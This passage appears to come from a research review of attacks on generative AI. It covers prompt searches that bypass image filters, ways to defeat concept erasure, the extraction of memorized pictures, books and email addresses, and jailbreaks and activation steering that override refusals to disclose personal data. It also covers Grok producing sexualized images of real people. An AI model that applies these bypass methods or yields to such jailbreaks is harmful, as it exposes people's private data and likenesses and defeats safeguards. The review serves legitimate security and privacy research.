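*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for prompts that get past filters. Its program replaces the sensitive words in a blocked prompt with other strings, often meaningless to a person, and sends the result to the generator. It uses reinforcement learning, adjusting its choices to earn a higher reward. A blocked prompt earns a penalty. If the generator returns a picture, the reward is the picture's similarity to the original request, so the program can't succeed by asking for something harmless. The attacker needs only black-box access to the generator and a local text encoder, which can differ from the generator's own.

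They tested 200 prompts for sexual, violent or disturbing pictures, and a harmless set about cats and dogs for which they built a filter. Across six filters on Stable Diffusion, the average bypass rate was 96%, with about 15 queries per prompt. On DALL·E 2, whose filter they could not inspect, it was 57%, with about 24 queries. Prompts that worked once on DALL·E 2 kept working. Against filters that check the picture, successful prompts worked again only about 60% to 70% of the time, because each run starts from new noise and produces a different picture.

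Getting past a filter may not give an attacker the pictures they wanted. Yang and colleagues used a standard measure to score how much sets of pictures differed from real explicit or violent images, with higher scores meaning a greater difference. Stable Diffusion without any filter scored 113, and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. The pictures from DALL·E 2 scored 187, so they may have been milder than the attacker wanted, although differences between the two generators could also raise the score. Yang and colleagues noted that a filter could reject words that appear in no dictionary, which would block this version of the attack but not one that used only real words.

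A later test found a lower success rate for SneakyPrompt. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) put a keyword filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried 14 kinds of risky content. The average success rate was 2% without an attack, 17% with SneakyPrompt and 64% with the best of the five attacks tested. Yang and colleagues had reported 100% for SneakyPrompt against a keyword filter. The gap is a reason not to treat their figure as typical, but it doesn't show that filters improved, because the two tests used different prompts and scoring.

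### Erasing a subject from the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight generator can switch its filter off. Concept erasure is meant to work even with the filter off, because it edits the model itself to stop it from drawing a given subject, such as nudity, an artist's style or a celebrity's face.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a well-known method from 2023, reverses the effect of a word. Let ε₀ be the noise the original model predicts without a prompt, and ε₁ its prediction when the prompt names the subject. The difference ε₁ − ε₀ moves the picture toward the subject. ESD trains the edited model to respond to the same prompt with

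ε₀ − η(ε₁ − ε₀)

where η sets the strength of the edit. If one number in the prediction is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, and η is 1, the edited model learns to predict 0.2. The word now moves the picture away from the subject.

This changes how the model responds to a particular word and similar words, but not necessarily what it draws from an embedding that wasn't used during the editing. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven erasure methods by looking for such embeddings. Five of the methods edit the model's weights, and the other two only steer generation.

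The researchers collected a few pictures of each erased subject from Google Images and added noise to them. They then adjusted an embedding v, without touching the model's weights, to minimize

‖ε − prediction(noisy picture, v)‖²

A low value means that v helps the model remove noise from pictures of the subject. The researchers put v into a prompt where the subject's name would normally go. (Two of the methods needed a modified formula.)

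For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognized the subject in 78% of the original model's pictures, 10% after erasure and 58% with the learned embedding, averaged over the seven methods. For the faces of two film stars, recognition fell from 91% to 8% after erasure and rose to about two-thirds with the embedding. On 4,703 prompts from a standard test of inappropriate pictures, a detector found about 100 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 26 after erasure and 171 with the embedding. The embedding can produce more nudity than the original model did because it specifies nudity directly, while many of the prompts don't mention it.

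Pham and colleagues tested whether the learned embedding might itself contain the subject, just as a prompt can contain the text a chatbot repeats. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's data, and the technique worked much worse on the missing digit. Embeddings learned on an edited model also made the original model draw the subject. Both results suggest that the ability to draw the subject was still in the weights and that erasure had mainly cut its connection to the usual words. They compare this to filtering the input. It also resembles the finding that deleting one direction from a chat model's activations brings back answers that refusal training had suppressed.

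Their results don't fully support their claim that all seven methods can be "fully circumvented". For one method, Forget-Me-Not, the learned embeddings produced no recognizable churches or English springer spaniels. The edit may have actually removed those subjects, it may have damaged the model, or the search may have failed, as searches for adversarial suffixes often do.

A customer of an online service also can't enter an embedding, only words. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, therefore searched for three to five real tokens to put in front of an ordinary prompt. They minimized nearly the same quantity as Pham and colleagues, using white-box access to the edited model and one target picture per attack. On a model edited with ESD, the share of pictures that a classifier labeled as Van Gogh's style rose from 2% to 32%, and the share with Van Gogh among its top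 three guesses rose from 16% to 76%. Churches came back in 60% of attempts, up from 14%, but garbage trucks in only 24%, up from 2%. Of 142 prompts for nudity, 76% succeeded, including those that had worked without the extra tokens. Finding the tokens for a harmful prompt took about 26 minutes on one graphics card.

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, did without access to the edited model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the forbidden subject, encoded them with a public text encoder f, and averaged the differences:

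c = average of [f(prompt with the subject) − f(prompt without it)]

This is the same subtraction that Arditi and colleagues later used to find a refusal direction. The researchers added a multiple of c to the embedding of an ordinary prompt and searched for tokens whose embedding came close to the result. They did all this before sending anything to the generator.

The table gives their success rates on ESD in percent, with and without Stable Diffusion's image filter. They used 95 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence:

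| Prompts | Nudity | Nudity, with filter | Violence | Violence, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.6 | 5.3 | 42.4 | 39.2 |
| Altered | 35.8 | 9.5 | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| At least one of three altered versions works | 55.8 | 22.1 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

The filter stopped more than half of the successful attacks for nudity but hardly any for violence, as expected, since its 17 subjects are all sexual. The edit itself was weak against violence, since the original prompts already worked 42% of the time. Violence is a vaguer subject than a church or a face, and the classifier that judged these pictures detects inappropriate content in general.

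Hsu and colleagues also tried their prompts on two commercial services, Midjourney and DALL·E 2. Both blocked nearly all the unaltered nudity prompts, and getting a picture took an average of about 37 further changes per prompt on Midjourney and 45 on DALL·E 2. Violence prompts took about 5 changes on Midjourney and 36 on DALL·E 2. The researchers attribute DALL·E 2's greater resistance partly to OpenAI's filtering of its training data. An attacker who gets past the filters can recover less from a model trained on few pictures of a subject.

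These erasure tests used Stable Diffusion models, mostly version 1.4. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) tested Flux, a newer family with a different architecture and text encoder, and found that erased versions were still unsafe under attack. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that uses only CLIP and a picture of the erased subject to find a matching text prompt. Developers of language models have tried similar edits, called unlearning.

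### Recovering training pictures

An image model can draw a church from general knowledge, but it can reproduce a particular photograph only if that photograph is stored in its weights. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested whether Stable Diffusion had memorized training pictures. The model suited this test because its 160 million training pictures were public, so the researchers could check every suspected copy against the original.

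They expected the model to memorize mainly pictures that appeared many times in its training data. The experiment went as follows:

1. Use CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among the training pictures, and select the 350,000 most duplicated ones.
2. Give the model each picture's caption as a prompt and generate 500 pictures from it, or 175 million in all.
3. Look for a group of at least ten among the 500 in which every picture is nearly identical to every other.
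4. Compare the pictures in such groups with the training picture.

The third step works because different starting noise should give different pictures. If the model keeps returning to the same one, it has probably memorized it. This step needs no access to the weights or the original picture. The measure of difference between two pictures with d numbers each is

distance = √[Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d]

The distance between two pictures is zero if they are identical and at most 1. At first, many unrelated pictures seemed alike because they had the same gray background. The researchers therefore cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of tiles.

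The researchers found 94 pictures within a distance of 0.15 from the original. They then inspected the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye, which brought the total to 109. That is about one in 3,200 of the captions they tried, and they chose those captions to favor success. Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, but the study could hardly have found many with fewer because it selected for duplication.

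Few pictures were recovered, but they matter for privacy because 58% of them had a recognizable person as the main subject. The count also leaves out some privacy harms. For example, when asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a recognizable picture of him that matched no training picture, so it did not count as extraction.

Image generators can also memorize pictures that appear only once in their training data. Nasr and colleagues ran the same test on Imagen, a larger, non-public Google model, and recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures. They also tested pictures that appeared once but were unlike anything else in the data, and recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Imagen had more capacity and trained for longer on fewer pictures, which probably explains the difference. In a smaller experiment, they trained 16 models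 on halves of CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny pictures, and generated about a million images. These contained copies of 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5% of the set.

Removing duplicates before training reduces memorization, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), but doesn't eliminate it. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and the commercial service Midjourney v4, using far less computation than the earlier attack. Some were what Webster calls template verbatims, which reproduce a training picture largely intact but change part of it. Such copies still turned up in systems whose developers had removed duplicates, and a test that compares whole pictures can miss them.

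Diffusion models may therefore have stored more training pictures than anyone has extracted. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods needed help such as known captions or access to the training set. Companies rarely publish either for their current generators, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on them. The 2023 results prove that diffusion models can store individual photographs, but they don't show how often the image models in today's chatbots do so.

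### Commercial models in 2026

Attacks on filters are easier to update, since they need only prompts and replies. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) got past both text and image filters on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DALL·E 3 by rewriting prompts. Recent generators can also draw long, readable text, so a picture of a poster or manual can contain instructions that a chatbot would refuse to write. *TYPO* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this newer problem.

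In a pilot test, Xie and colleagues sent 400 harmful requests to one of Google's Gemini image models, asking once for text and once for a picture. The model complied with the picture requests 43.8 percentage points more often. They conclude that safety training for written replies does not reliably carry over to text inside pictures. This would be a case of mismatched generalization, but the pilot is weak evidence for it because the picture prompt asked for an image containing the words of the request. The model could therefore comply by printing the request without answering it.

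Their main experiment used a stricter standard. A language model rewrote each request and chose a visual format for it, and GPT-5 scored the resulting picture from 0 to 5 for how severe and usable its content was. A score of at least 4 counted as a success, and lower scores led to another attempt. The table gives success rates in percent on requests from AdvBench, including two older attacks that the researchers ran for comparison:

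| Model | Request alone | SneakyPrompt | PAIR | TYPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 0 | 13 | 46 | 95 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 12 | 27 | 55 | 96 |
| Qwen-Image-2 (Alibaba) | 10 | 27 | 59 | 93 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite (ByteDance) | 29 | 34 | 58 | 91 |

The new attack needed fewer than three rounds on average and cost less than four cents per request on GPT-Image-2. Human reviewers agreed with more than 95% of the scores, so false successes from repeated attempts can't explain most of the result. SneakyPrompt's low rates don't fairly measure the 2023 method, which its developers built to produce forbidden scenes rather than pages of text.

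A plain request for harmful text usually failed, so these services had a working safeguard that the attack defeated. The researchers couldn't identify which safeguard it was, because they saw only a picture or a rejection.

Xie and colleagues also tried adding filters of their own. The most promising one extracted the text from the finished picture and passed it to a safety classifier. It missed only 9% of attacks with ordinary lettering but 81% of those with the most effective unusual layout, because the software had trouble reading altered text that people could still read. Encoded requests can get past a chatbot's filter in a similar way, when the chatbot is able to decode them but the weaker filter isn't.

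None of these numbers is an overall failure rate for commercial image services. They also aren't comparable with OpenAI's figure of about 1% for the newer GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, which OpenAI obtained using its own prompts and policies.

### Pictures of real people: missing or defeated safeguards

Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, is the most prominent case of an image generator producing sexualized pictures of real people. In late December 2025 it gained a feature for altering photographs and videos. Harrison Dupré reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) that users soon discovered they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs without their consent. Grok produced millions of sexualized images, mainly of women and girls, and the company took weeks to bring the problem under control.

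On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer xAI, and related companies. Oregon's attorney general said the company had knowingly designed the product without obviously necessary safeguards (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 2026). A related allegation concerns a mode intended for nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). The company replied that the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had tightened its protections earlier in the year.

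The states say the safeguards were missing or deliberately weak, while the company says users defeated them. Only the company's account would make the case comparable to a jailbreak. If a plain request was enough, as Harrison Dupré's description of the first weeks suggests, the episode shows what happens when a service does not block such requests, but gives little evidence of how well a serious safeguard would hold. Both accounts could also be partly true, if plain requests worked at first and users looked for ways around the later restrictions. Stable Diffusion had both problems in 2022.

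Other reports don't settle the matter. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. The lawsuit is compatible with either account. A month earlier, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described an investigation that found such images still on the platform. This points to poor moderation of stored pictures, but it doesn't necessarily mean Grok was still making them. The company's logs would be better evidence because they would show how often Grok rejected a request before the user got a picture, and how much the user had to change the wording.

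## Memorized text and personal data checked against known sources

Text is easier to check against its source than a picture is, because two passages either match token for token or they don't. Personal data is harder to check this way, because an item such as an email address is only a few tokens long, and a model may be able to guess it without ever having seen it.

### The 50-token test

In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens from a text in the training data, gives the model the first 50 and lets it write the next 50. The model always picks the most probable next token, a setting called greedy decoding, so the result is the same every time. The passage counts as extracted if the model's 50 tokens match the original exactly.

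The test works better on base models than on chatbots, which tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it. Most results therefore come from models without refusal training. These results measure how much material refusals would have to block.

Researchers insist on matches of fifty tokens, or about 37 English words. Cooper explains that each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, which makes a chance match much less likely. Anyone might write the five words "two cups on the table". A prompt can also give away the words of a short match without quoting them. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk to the marsh, a good model might well write eight consecutive words of the original novel just by turning the summary back into a story.

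The dispute over the five-word matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows how much the threshold matters. For 24 of its 243 book-model pairs, the study reported that the model had memorized 20% to 51% of the book, although no single reply matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. The study did not run the same procedure on books published after the models' training as a control, so it does not show how high the score can go without memorization.

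The standard test requires the researcher to already have the text. It can establish that a model memorized a passage, but it provides little evidence of what someone without the text could obtain.

### Extraction without the source text

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, looked for memorized text without knowing what it would be. Their target was GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had built the training data from public web pages but had not released it, so the researchers could not tune their attack to the answers. They worked as follows:

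1. Generate a large and varied collection of texts from GPT-2.
2. Rank the texts by how probable they are, in most cases by comparing GPT-2's probability with an estimate from another source, such as a second language model.
3. Take the 100 top candidates from each of 18 versions of the procedure, or 1,800 in all.
4. Search for the candidates on the internet, and have OpenAI check them against the training data.

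The comparison in the second step separates memorized text from text that is merely predictable. Any language model assigns a high probability to a common phrase, but it should assign a low probability to a string of random characters unless the string was in its training data.

More than 600 of the 1,800 candidates were exact copies of training text, and for the best version of the procedure, 67% of its candidates were. One copy contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The person had published these as contact details for a software project, but GPT-2 could reproduce them in an unrelated setting, which the researchers still regard as a privacy violation.

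GPT-2 memorized some individual passages even though, on average, it predicted its training data only about 10% better than new text. Many people had assumed that a model with such a small gap would not memorize text, because heavy memorization usually produces a much larger one. Some of the memorized passages appeared in only one document, but the model still saw them repeatedly, because OpenAI ran the training data through it about 12 times and a string can occur more than once in a document.

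The total of 600 reflects the effort of checking more than how much GPT-2 had memorized. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) automated the check with open models whose training data is public. A billion tokens generated by GPT-Neo 6B, a base model with six billion weights, contained 591,475 different 50-token sequences from its training data. With 500 times as much output, the number rose to more than 30 million.

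### What raises memorization

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, when the text occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt contains more of the original. All three relationships were log-linear, so each tenfold increase in model size, repetition or prompt length adds roughly the same amount of reproduced text.

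A model's size and the repetition of text in its training data affect what it stores. Prompt length affects how much of that text a test can find, so a low result with short prompts may reflect a weak test. Carlini and colleagues also found that these relationships were more complicated across model families, so a larger model from one company has not necessarily memorized more than a smaller one from another.

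More recent results are mostly consistent with these findings. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, tested prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens and generally found more memorization with longer prompts and larger models, although the largest model in one family broke the pattern. It counted a match of only 15 tokens as memorization, so some matches may be coincidences. Developers remove duplicates before training partly because repeated text is more likely to be memorized. Differentially private training offers another protection by limiting how much any single example can affect the weights.

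### From one attempt to a probability

A greedy test gives a yes or no for each passage, but chatbots usually generate text with some randomness, and users can ask again. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues showed how a greedy test can miss a passage that is easy to extract. They gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens, but the model ranked the correct 37th token second most likely, so the output diverged from the passage and never returned to it. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts.

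They therefore proposed measuring P, the probability of the exact continuation. If each of its 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, then P is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The number of attempts n needed to see the passage at least once with probability q is

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − P)

For a 90% chance of at least one success, n must be about 450 attempts. A greedy test would also succeed here, since a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the first choice. But if one of the 50 correct tokens were a second choice with a probability of 0.4, the greedy test would fail every time, while sampling would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,000 attempts.

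A researcher can measure the risk without generating those replies by feeding the complete passage through the model once, reading off the 50 probabilities and multiplying them. To check this method, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the formula.

The number of attempts that makes an attack impractical depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who can test credit card numbers elsewhere needs only one correct number among hundreds of wrong ones. But a reader who wants a novel can't tell which of 450 continuations is real, and would have to repeat the process for every few lines. The greedy test also underestimates extraction most for larger models and for text that appears often in the training data, where memorization is greatest.

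### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied this measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models (13 in the study's first version). The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half of the books at random. The rest included popular titles, obscure titles, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

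The extraction test moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with the second 50. A passage counted as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Coverage is the share of the book that lies within at least one extracted 50-token continuation.

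On average, the models seemed to have memorized very little. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But that average includes books the model had stored almost completely, such as George Orwell's *1984*. The table gives coverage in percent for two books at stricter thresholds. All three models had Books3 in their training data:

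| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
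| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

None of the models had memorized more than a trace of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Popular books tended to be memorized more, probably because other websites quote them. Among models of similar size, Llama 3.1 70B's memorized passages covered 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model. Memorization evidently depends on training choices as well as model size.

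Longer prompts let the researchers extract much more of some books. They could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. To rule out the possibility that the model was simply predicting what came next from the longer prompts, they ran the same test on books from 2025, which came out after its training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. In one of these novels, the most predictable passage had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, even with the longest prompts.

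Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. A match therefore proves that a model memorized the words, but it may have learned them from another source.

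These tests still required a copy of the book for the prompts, but the researchers extracted *Harry Potter* without one. They gave Llama 3.1 70B six tokens from the first line and had it generate 50 tokens at a time, using its own output as the prompt for the next step. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable, rather than random sampling. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most differences were in formatting.

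The researchers do not consider this extreme case typical of the other books, but it shows that the need for the source text does not reliably prevent extraction. It also supports the inference about refusal training. If a chat model built on these weights declines to write out the novel, the weights most likely still contain it.

### Email addresses: recalled or guessed?

A 50-token match cannot be used to check an email address, which is much shorter. Studies of personal data have instead relied heavily on the known addresses in the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages from some 150 employees of a failed American energy company. Many models were trained on these emails.

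Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT people's names and asked for their email addresses. They tested 88 addresses at Enron's domain that appeared often in the company's emails, 100 rarer ones at other domains, and the addresses of 50 computer science professors. They asked both directly and after a jailbreak prompt that had ChatGPT play an unrestricted version of itself.

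The multi-step version added an invented turn in which ChatGPT seemed to have accepted that role, then asked for the address and invited a guess. In a further variant, the researchers drew five replies and took the most common answer. The table gives the number of correct addresses:

| Prompt | 88 frequent Enron addresses | 100 infrequent addresses | 50 professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
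| Jailbreak | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| Multi-step jailbreak | 37 | 0 | 2 |
| Multi-step, most common of five answers | 52 | 0 | 2 |

The jailbreaks clearly weakened ChatGPT's refusals. Of the 88 frequent cases, it gave something in the form of an address for none when asked directly, 46 with the simple jailbreak and 85 with the multi-step one. Even with the direct prompt, at least one of five sampled replies was correct for 7 of the 88 people.

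It is much less clear that ChatGPT memorized the addresses. Most of the frequent ones consist of the first name, a dot and the last name before Enron's domain, so a person who knew this rule could guess many of them without having seen one. For the infrequent addresses, which followed no company rule, the multi-step jailbreak produced 97 answers, all wrong. This result is consistent with guessing, but also with memorization, because models memorize frequent text better. The test cannot distinguish the two because it has no group of addresses that were frequent but hard to guess. Li and colleagues acknowledge that success with rule-based addresses does not establish memorization.

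Phone numbers are harder to derive from a name than email addresses are. ChatGPT got none completely right, out of 300 from the Enron emails and 50 from the professors, although it offered 121 numbers with the multi-step jailbreak. A long Enron email that ChatGPT reproduced word for word is better evidence of memorization. The experiment shows that jailbreaks could overcome refusals and, separately, that ChatGPT had memorized some of the emails, but it does not show how many people's addresses it had stored.

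Web search also complicates tests of memorization, because a system can look up personal data instead of recalling it from its weights. Li and colleagues directly questioned the New Bing, a Microsoft service that combined a version of ChatGPT with a search engine. It gave the correct email address for 47 of the 50 professors and the correct phone number for 24. The researchers attribute most of this to the search engine, since the New Bing tended to cite the same pages as an ordinary Bing search. It could even restore an address that its owner had disguised by writing "[at]" instead of "@". The source of the address makes little difference to the professor, but a test of memorization has to be run with search off.

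### Newer jailbreaks aimed at personal data

In *PIG* (2025), Wang, Cao and colleagues adapted the gradient search used to find adversarial suffixes so that it could extract personal data. The method puts several invented questions and answers about private details before the real question, then replaces tokens in those examples to make a compliant answer more probable. They optimized the prompts on open models and sent the successful ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, where the attack succeeded on average 87.1% and 58.6% of the time, respectively.

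Those two figures come from an attack that got the model to repeat made-up bank account numbers, passwords and similar details that the researchers had placed in the system prompt. This is a real risk for a company that puts customer records in its chatbot's prompt, but the attack did not extract memorized data from the model's weights.

The test of recall for Enron addresses covered only four small open models. When the prompt contained no examples of names with their addresses, the attack eliminated refusals in all four models, but none of the addresses they gave was correct. With five examples in the prompt, the models got between 41% and 62.5% right. The examples may have helped the models retrieve memorized addresses, but they may also have shown them how Enron formed its addresses. A study that counted only refusals would have reported complete success in both cases.

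In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used white-box access instead of a special prompt. They asked open models about the sexual orientation of 863 public figures for whom this information was public. Without any attack, seven models disclosed an answer for 1.5% to 84% of the figures, depending on the model, so developers evidently disagree about whether a chatbot should answer such questions.

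The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict a refusal from the output of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They used the weights w of the most accurate classifiers to alter the output a of those heads:

a′ = a + αw

A negative α moves the model away from refusing, much as removing the refusal direction does. The test covered only people about whom the model had not previously disclosed an answer. With a negative α, Llama 2 7B disclosed an answer for 81.6% of these people, Qwen 2.5 7B for 96.0%, and GLM-4 for 80.3%.

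Each of these rates counts a success if any of 66 combinations of settings produced an answer, true or not. GPT-4o-mini judged that 69% to 90% of the people with at least one disclosure had at least one factual one. This is weak evidence of recall, because the question has only a few likely answers and the model had up to 66 chances to produce the right one. GPT-4o-mini also relied on its own memory to judge the answers. The researchers checked some replies by hand but stopped once they had confirmed ten cases, so their check doesn't provide an estimate of how often the judge was wrong.

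The extra details in the confirmed replies are more convincing. Some replies correctly named a partner, which a model can hardly guess. The experiment therefore shows that, for a few well-known people, the model had refused to give real personal information that was in its weights. It doesn't show how often this is true for people who are not famous.

Models can also infer personal facts that they never memorized. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, give the example of a post that mentions traffic near the "Industrial Area", a glass of karak tea and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. A reader who knows the region can infer that the writer probably lives in Qatar and is about 30. The researchers had language models make such inferences from 525 invented conversations. The people in them do not exist, so a correct answer could only come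 from the text in the prompt. Removing a person's data from the training set would not prevent this kind of disclosure.

### Real addresses from a blank email header

Makhlouf and colleagues also ran the most careful of these Enron tests. They used seven open base models, all trained on The Pile, a public collection that includes the Enron emails. They listed every email address and phone number found in both the original emails and The Pile (86,689 addresses and 27,262 numbers) and compared the models' output with the list.

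One of their prompts was only a blank email header, with the sender, recipient and subject left empty. They sent such headers 5,000 times to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different real addresses. They also contained thousands of others: only 7.5% of the 4,963 strings that looked like email addresses were on the list. With GPT-Neo 1.3B and prompts that asked for an email address, the share was lower still, at 27 of 1,632. A study that counted everything with the form of an address would have overstated the confirmed leak about 60-fold. (Some of the unlisted addresses may be real ones from other parts of The Pile, so the confirmed figure is a minimum.)

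The blank header recovered nearly as many addresses as a prompt made from the opening words of real training emails, which recovered 413, so an attacker would not need to know anything about the people in the data. Real text helped more with phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180.

Larger models leaked more. Among four Pythia models that differed only in size, the average number of real addresses rose from 1 in the smallest to 263 in the largest, which had 1.4 billion weights. Repetition in the training data had an even clearer effect. This table combines all the models and prompts:

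| Times the address occurs in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

An address in an email signature gets copied into every reply, so it can easily appear 50 times. Someone whose address appears on a single web page is at much lower risk, at least with models of this size. These models are tiny by current standards, and memorization grows with size, so the percentages for a large model could be considerably higher.

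Checking against the training data still does not fully separate recall from guessing. A model that has learned the common first names, last names and address format at Enron will sometimes put together a real person's address. Makhlouf and colleagues reasonably count this as a leak, because the person's contact details are exposed either way. But a guessed address is not stored in the weights. A better test would search the output for real Enron addresses that are missing from The Pile. Any that appeared would have to be guesses or come from some other source, and their number would indicate how many of the 374 might be guesses too.

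### Company promises and current models

Li and colleagues note that OpenAI has said it fine-tuned GPT-4 to reject requests for private information. In their own 2023 test of ChatGPT, direct requests almost always failed, which is consistent with this kind of training having an effect, but a jailbreak could easily reverse that effect. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, and found that some of the companies also try to protect personal data at an earlier stage, by removing it from the text they collect on the web.

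Such statements describe what a company tries to do without giving a failure rate. According to Hayes and colleagues, developers have published extraction rates for training data in the technical reports for several models up to 2024, including versions of Gemini and Llama. But those rates mostly come from a single greedy attempt per passage, which underestimates extraction. An average over the training data can also hide a passage, or information about a person, that the model has memorized well.

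None of the studies of personal data described here measured recall in a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The closest model to a current commercial chatbot was ChatGPT in early 2023. A later attack also got ChatGPT to release personal data by making it repeat a single word. The tests on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 used data in the prompt, and the GPT-J results come from a base model that was not trained to refuse. These results don't establish that today's chatbots hand out Enron addresses at these rates, or that their training has solved the problem. Newer models are larger, which favors memorization, but they may also have cleaner data and firmer refusals, and no result here shows which effect is stronger.

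Outsiders would also have trouble running the most important test, which is whether chatbots reproduce their users' conversations. King and colleagues found that all six companies appear to train on these conversations by default, and that some keep them indefinitely, though people discuss their health, families and work in them. The Enron studies were possible because anyone can download the emails and compare them with a model's output. No public copy of the chatbot conversations exists, so only the companies can check for them. They could add randomly generated names and phone numbers to the training data, then try to extract them from the finished chatbot with and without a jailbreak. A chatbot would be very unlikely to guess these details, so a correct answer would indicate memorization.

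## Extraction from deployed chatbots

To get training data out of a deployed chatbot, researchers have to overcome both its tendency to reply to a text instead of continuing it and any training to refuse requests for memorized text. They usually see only the replies, and they have to recognize training data that the company has never published.

### Repeating one word

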